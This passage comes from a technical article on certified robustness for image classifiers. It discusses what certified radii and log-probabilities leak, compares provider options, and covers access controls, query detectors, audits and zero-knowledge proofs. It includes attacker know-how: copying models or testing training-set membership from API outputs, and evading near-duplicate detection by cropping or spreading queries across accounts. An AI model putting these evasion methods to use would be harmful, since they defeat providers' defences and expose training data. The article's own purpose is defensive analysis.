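An attacker can recover a rounded radius in the same way, by moving the input until the answer changes. But while a language-model provider can remove the logit bias, a classifier provider can't stop customers from choosing their inputs. Withholding digits of the radius may therefore give weaker protection than the language-model companies got.

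Restricting these outputs also makes it harder for customers to hold the provider accountable. Finlayson and colleagues argue that customers can use the same leaks to detect certain model updates or to identify which model produced an output. Similarly, a customer who saved the certified radii for a fixed set of images would probably notice if the provider replaced the model without telling them.

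As of early 2026, OpenAI offered log-probabilities on some models but not others, according to posts on its developer forum. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (models that work through a problem before answering). A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* could still get log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by turning reasoning off, but not when also requiring the answer to follow a set format. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, another user reports a working request for the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 nano, a non-reasoning model.

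A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction on reasoning models to o1-preview. The user's explanation is a guess, and none of these posts gives OpenAI's reason, so the restriction may be unrelated to model theft.

### The options compared

The table applies to the settings used for the cat photograph. "Valid" means the customer can rely on the returned guarantee, apart from rounding errors and the usual failure probability.

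| Option | What the customer keeps | What still leaks | Is the guarantee valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | The class | The boundary, through repeated searches; enough to copy the model | The API gives none |
| Label with yes or no at one fixed radius | The class and whether it meets the limit | The surface where the radius equals the limit | Yes |
| Label only if certified at a fixed radius | A certified class or no answer | The edges of the region where the model abstains | Yes |
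| Radius rounded down in steps of 0.25 | The class and a radius up to 0.25 too low | Up to 3 bits per answer; the full radius after about 14 queries if the boundary is flat | Yes |
| Radius rounded up or to the nearest step | The class and an unreliable radius | About the same as rounding down | No, whenever the radius goes up |
| Random amount subtracted from the radius | The class and a radius 0.175 too low on average | The radius to within 0.01 after 34 to 100 queries | Yes |
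| Symmetric noise added to the radius | The class and an unreliable radius | The radius to within 0.01 after about 100 queries | No, for about half of answers |
| Full radius with a shared fixed seed | The class and a repeatable radius | Very precise differences between neighbouring inputs | Only for inputs chosen without probing the noise |
| Radius from 1,000 copies instead of 100,000 | The class and a smaller, less precise radius | The same information after 100 times as many queries | Yes |
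| Full radius with new noise each time | The class and the largest certified radius | About 7 useful bits per answer | Yes |

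## Who should receive certificates, and can robustness be shown without them?

Every option compared so far gives all callers the same kind of response, but a provider can also vary the response by caller. People disagree about whether anyone outside the provider should see certificates.

### The case for secrecy

Cullen and colleagues take the strictest position. In *Et Tu Certifications* they call certificates and vote shares "highly confidential information that must not be released", and extend the warning to future certification methods. In their 2025 position paper, they would give certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

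Their first argument is that adding certification could make a model less secure, because a certificate shows an attacker where adversarial examples cannot be. This only follows if the attacker can see or reconstruct the certificates, so a provider who computes them but keeps them private does not reveal this information.

Second, they argue that people will misread certificates. A radius of 2 means little to someone who doesn't know how far apart the inputs usually are, because every image in a dataset might be within that distance of the customer's photograph, or none might be.

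The guarantee also depends on how the attacker's change is measured. If an attacker changes all d input values by the same amount, an L2 radius of r guarantees the prediction only for changes of up to r/√d per value. For the cat photograph's radius of 0.63, that is about 2.9 brightness steps on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4 of a step on an ImageNet photograph. A customer who reads "certified" as "safe from small changes" would be badly wrong about the ImageNet photograph. Cullen and colleagues call the likely result "security theater", in which a company relies on the certificate and neglects its other defences.

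People can misread certificates, but withholding them does little to prevent this. A company could still advertise a "certified" model without showing anyone the radii, and customers would have even less to check the claim against. The risk of misreading is a reason to explain certificates better.

### The case for disclosure

In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) want model owners to be able to publish proofs of robustness. They point out that regulators and customers increasingly ask for formal guarantees. In their example, a hospital trains a model to predict patients' risk from reported symptoms, and anyone deciding whether to deploy it needs assurance that a typo in the symptoms wouldn't change the prediction.

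Under Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about its design except the key. By that standard, a defence that works only while attackers don't know the radii is weak. But the principle is about designs, and a provider can publish the smoothing code, the noise level and the number of copies while withholding individual radii. Cullen and colleagues would probably accept this, since they call for open certification code that outsiders can audit in their position paper.

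A certified ball also stays valid no matter who knows about it. If no change smaller than 0.63 can alter the label, telling an attacker the radius doesn't make such a change possible. Cullen and colleagues agree that their attack leaves the certificates intact. It finds adversarial examples outside the ball, which the certificate doesn't cover. The ball's validity doesn't matter to someone who wants to copy the model or learn about its training data.

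The strongest argument for disclosure is that people need evidence of robustness, but providing it doesn't require giving every caller a radius for every input. Most of the harm depends on how many certified responses a caller can get and whether they choose the inputs. A patient who sees one radius for one photograph learns very little about the model, while a caller with thousands of certified responses could estimate attack directions or train a copy. Membership inference is an exception because it needs only one response per record.

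### Permissions, prices and logs

The simplest control is to let any customer request a label but only approved accounts request a certificate. Oksuz and colleagues report that an earlier review recommended this kind of role-based access for explanations. The control fails if an ordinary account can collect the base classifier's votes and calculate the radius from them, so the provider has to restrict access to the votes too.

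A provider could also charge what a certificate costs to compute. Cohen and colleagues reported that an ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds, which would cost about 6 cents if a graphics card costs $2 an hour. An attacker would pay about $92 for 1,500 certificates and get only a poor estimate of one direction on an ImageNet photograph. But testing whether one person's record was in the training data would cost 6 cents, and ranking 1,000 photographs by fragility would cost $61. If the provider replaced sampling with a fast predictor, computing would cost almost nothing, and the provider would have to base the price on the information released instead.

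Query limits have the same weakness. A limit of 500 certificates a day makes an attacker wait three days for 1,500 radii, but still allows 500 membership tests a day. Oksuz and colleagues note that copying a model from a few counterfactuals can look like ordinary use, and that an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. Checking the identity of each customer who receives certificates makes it harder to use many accounts.

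Logs help a provider investigate misuse, but a log that pairs customers with radii is sensitive. In the earlier insurance example, an observer who knew everything about a person except their age could work out their age from the radius. For stored explanations, Oksuz and colleagues list encryption, restricted access, deletion after a set period and a record of who has looked at them, and the same controls make sense for radii.

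### Detecting near-identical queries

Many attacks submit slightly different versions of one image, so a provider can compare each query with earlier ones and flag an account that sends too many close matches. It can store short fingerprints instead of the images themselves, using a method that gives similar images similar fingerprints.

How well this works depends on the attack. The distances below are calculated, not measured in tests of a detector. For comparison, two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs are typically about 19 apart in L2 distance.

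| What the attacker wants | Queries | Typical distance between queries | Would a distance check notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack direction, from radii | 1,500 | 1.4 | Yes |
| One withheld radius, from base-classifier labels at σ = 0.5 | 7,300 | 39 | No, though the images are visibly noisy |
| A copy of the model, from ordinary photographs | 3,000 | 19 | No |
| The most fragile of 1,000 photographs | 1,000 | 19 | No |
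| Whether one record was in the training data | 1 | None | No |

The noisy copies differ more from each other in their raw pixels than unrelated photographs do, so a check that compares raw pixels would miss them. The provider could remove the noise before comparing images, or flag images with heavy noise.

An attacker who knows about the detector might adapt by shifting or cropping the image slightly. This is promising because it can change the raw distance a great deal while hardly affecting the classifier's answer. The provider then needs fingerprints that are unaffected by shifts and crops, but these will also match more queries from honest users, such as several photographs of the same mole. Making the changes larger is not much use for finding a direction, because changes big enough to look like unrelated photographs would usually leave the area the attacker wants to measure.

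Splitting the queries across several accounts defeats a detector that checks each account separately. Comparing all accounts would catch this, but only while the provider keeps the fingerprints, so a patient attacker could wait for them to expire.

Oksuz and colleagues discuss PRADA, a defence against model copying that monitors queries for signs of extraction. They conclude that PRADA and query budgets make extraction harder but miss attacks that need few queries or use many identities. Their evidence concerns explanations, but these defences would have the same gap for radii. For example, 785 exact radii are enough to reveal a linear classifier for MNIST digits, and they can come from unrelated images.

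### Reporting on the whole model

A provider can publish certified accuracy for a test set, as Cohen and colleagues did for ImageNet, instead of returning a radius for each query. Buyers can use these figures to compare models, and an attacker learns almost nothing about any particular image.

The provider should report certified accuracy at only a few distances. An exact curve drops at the radius of every correctly classified test image, so it would reveal all of those radii, although not which image each belongs to. Small or changing test sets can also reveal individual results. If the provider adds one image and the number certified goes from 600 of 1,000 to 601 of 1,001, anyone who sees both figures can tell that the new image was certified.

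Sampling error is easy to control. With 500 test images and a certified accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, and with 10,000 images it is 0.5. The choice of images matters more than sampling error. Cullen and colleagues warn that results on the usual research datasets may not transfer to other data, so a hospital would learn more from 500 of its own scans than from 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

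The provider can also use certificates internally and return only labels. Cullen and colleagues suggest treating a certificate as one input to an organisation's risk controls, alongside fixed rules, automated screening and human reviewers. They add that a small organisation might satisfy an auditor just by recording its certificates. In their view, the only reliable signal is a missing certificate. A provider could therefore send uncertified inputs to a reviewer, but shouldn't exempt inputs with large radii from other checks, because adversarial examples can have large radii too.

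An outside auditor can check all this, but needs considerable access. Zhong and colleagues object that handing over the weights exposes trade secrets, enables stronger attacks and may reveal training data, which for a hospital could include protected patient information. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) warn in *FairProof* that the company could show the auditor one model and use another for its customers.

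### Proving a certificate without revealing the weights

The company can use cryptography to address both objections. It publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows a reader that a statement about those weights is true and reveals nothing else. If the company later replaces the model, its proofs will no longer match the commitment.

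Yadav and colleagues use this to prove fairness. Their certificate is a distance within which a person's prediction doesn't depend on a sensitive attribute, such as whether a loan applicant is a foreign worker. The company sets that attribute to each possible value, calculates a certified radius over the remaining attributes, and reports the smallest radius. If the radius is 0.4 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", the certificate is 0.3.

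A piecewise linear network divides the input space into regions with flat walls. To find each radius, the method starts in the applicant's region and moves outwards through the nearest walls until it reaches one where the class changes. It measures the distance to the infinite plane containing each wall, which is never greater than the distance to the wall itself. This gives a lower bound on the true radius, and the proof takes much less computation.

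On German Credit, a dataset of loan applications, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average and filled 43.5 kilobytes. The networks had only two hidden layers of at most eight neurons each, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

The proof hides the weights, but the applicant still gets the radius, so they can infer everything that a caller could infer from an ordinary certified response. This response may even be more informative, because the calculation has no sampling error to obscure small differences. The proof also reveals how many walls the search crossed.

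Zhong and colleagues' system, PANDA, reveals less because it proves a yes-or-no claim at one fixed distance. It uses CROWN, a bound propagation method that bounds each layer's values above and below by linear functions of the input. The company runs CROWN normally, commits to the weights and all intermediate results, and then proves the results are consistent.

The difficult step is proving that a neuron's curved response stays between two straight lines at all of the infinitely many points in an interval. For the S-shaped curves that many networks use, the gap between line and curve can be smallest only at an end of the interval or where the two have the same slope. The slopes match at two points at most, so four checks are enough. The obvious version of these checks would have made the company declare whether each of those two points was inside the interval, which would leak information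 about the weights. Zhong and colleagues therefore designed slightly stricter conditions that don't require this.

Their tests used one processor core for each model:

| Network | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text classifier, 128 neurons per hidden layer | 23 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 3 MB |
| MNIST digits, 2.9 million parameters, piecewise linear | 226 seconds | 9.6 seconds | 17 MB |
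| The same size, with an S-shaped response (tanh) | 334 seconds | 14.3 seconds | 32 MB |

CROWN alone took 0.44 seconds on the second network, so proving the result took about 500 times as long as computing it.

The public statement still contains the input, the distance, the claim and the size of every layer, so a company can't publish a proof about a patient's scan without publishing the scan. The company should choose the distance, because a customer who can request proofs at any distance can find the radius by bisection.

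The code that Zhong and colleagues tested omits the zero-knowledge part for simplicity, and they warn against using it to protect a real model. They expect the full version to be slower by a small constant factor. The proof applies to a version of the calculation with rounded numbers, and they checked only by experiment that rounding did not change the results. They describe a rival system, Azkaban, as handling rounding rigorously but with slower and much larger proofs. A company could also publish proofs only for inputs that pass, but an auditor can prevent this by choosing the inputs after the company has committed to its weights.

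*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) presents SecureCROWN, a system that also keeps the input private. The customer and the company run the verification together without the company seeing the input or the customer seeing the weights. According to Zhong and colleagues, SecureCROWN assumes that the company follows the protocol honestly, and nobody else can check the result.

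None of these systems covers randomized smoothing. A proof for a smoothed classifier would have to cover up to 100,000 forward passes and show that the company hadn't picked favourable noise.

Proving one fact about the whole model may be more practical. In *FairZK*, Zhang and Dong (2025) proved a fairness bound for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Their system includes an efficient proof for the spectral norm of a matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input. Multiplying the spectral norms of a network's layers gives the simplest Lipschitz bound, so a company might be able to adapt the method to prove that bound once. If the company used the abstaining network of Leino and colleagues and also proved that it had calculated each answer correctly, every label would then carry a guarantee at a fixed distance. Zhang and Dong did not test this use.

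### An example: a skin photograph classifier

Suppose a company sells a smoothed classifier for skin photographs, with σ = 0.5. Patients use it through a phone app, a hospital uses it in clinics, and an auditor inspects it every year. The figures are illustrative.

| Recipient | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Patient | The label |
| Hospital | The label, and whether the radius is at least 0.5; certified accuracy on its own photographs |
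| Auditor | Full radii and vote counts for photographs the auditor chooses; the code and settings |

Anyone can install the app, so the company can't treat its users as trusted, and a patient has no obvious use for a radius. The company still certifies every photograph internally. With 1,000 noisy copies, which take about a second at the ImageNet speed, it can certify a radius of 0.5 when 90% of the votes agree. A dermatologist reviews the photographs that don't reach that radius. The app should release every result at the same time the next morning, because delaying only some would reveal which photographs failed.

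The hospital has to decide which photographs need a second reader, so it only needs a yes or no on whether each prediction is certified at radius 0.5. It should also give a random sample of the "yes" photographs a second reading, since a wrong diagnosis can be certified. The company limits the account to 500 photographs a day, so someone who stole the password would get only a poor estimate of one attack direction in three days. The near-identical images they submitted would probably trigger an alert first. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from testing whether a particular patient was in the training data, so the hospital needs individual logins and a record of each query.

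The auditor needs full radii to find mistakes in the certification itself, but can work on the company's computers and publish only totals. After the company commits to its weights, the auditor chooses 3,000 photographs. Certifying them, using 100,000 copies of each photograph, takes about four days on one graphics card. The auditor then attacks the model inside each certified ball. If no attack succeeds, the auditor can be 95% confident that the same attacks would work on fewer than about 0.1% of similar photographs. The auditor should also send some of the photographs through the app and the hospital's account to check that the live model gives the same labels.

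If a network as small as the MNIST one were accurate enough for the task, the company could use bound propagation and give the hospital proofs instead of asking it to trust the "yes". At 226 seconds each, 500 proofs would take about 31 hours of processor time, so two cores could keep up with a day's photographs.
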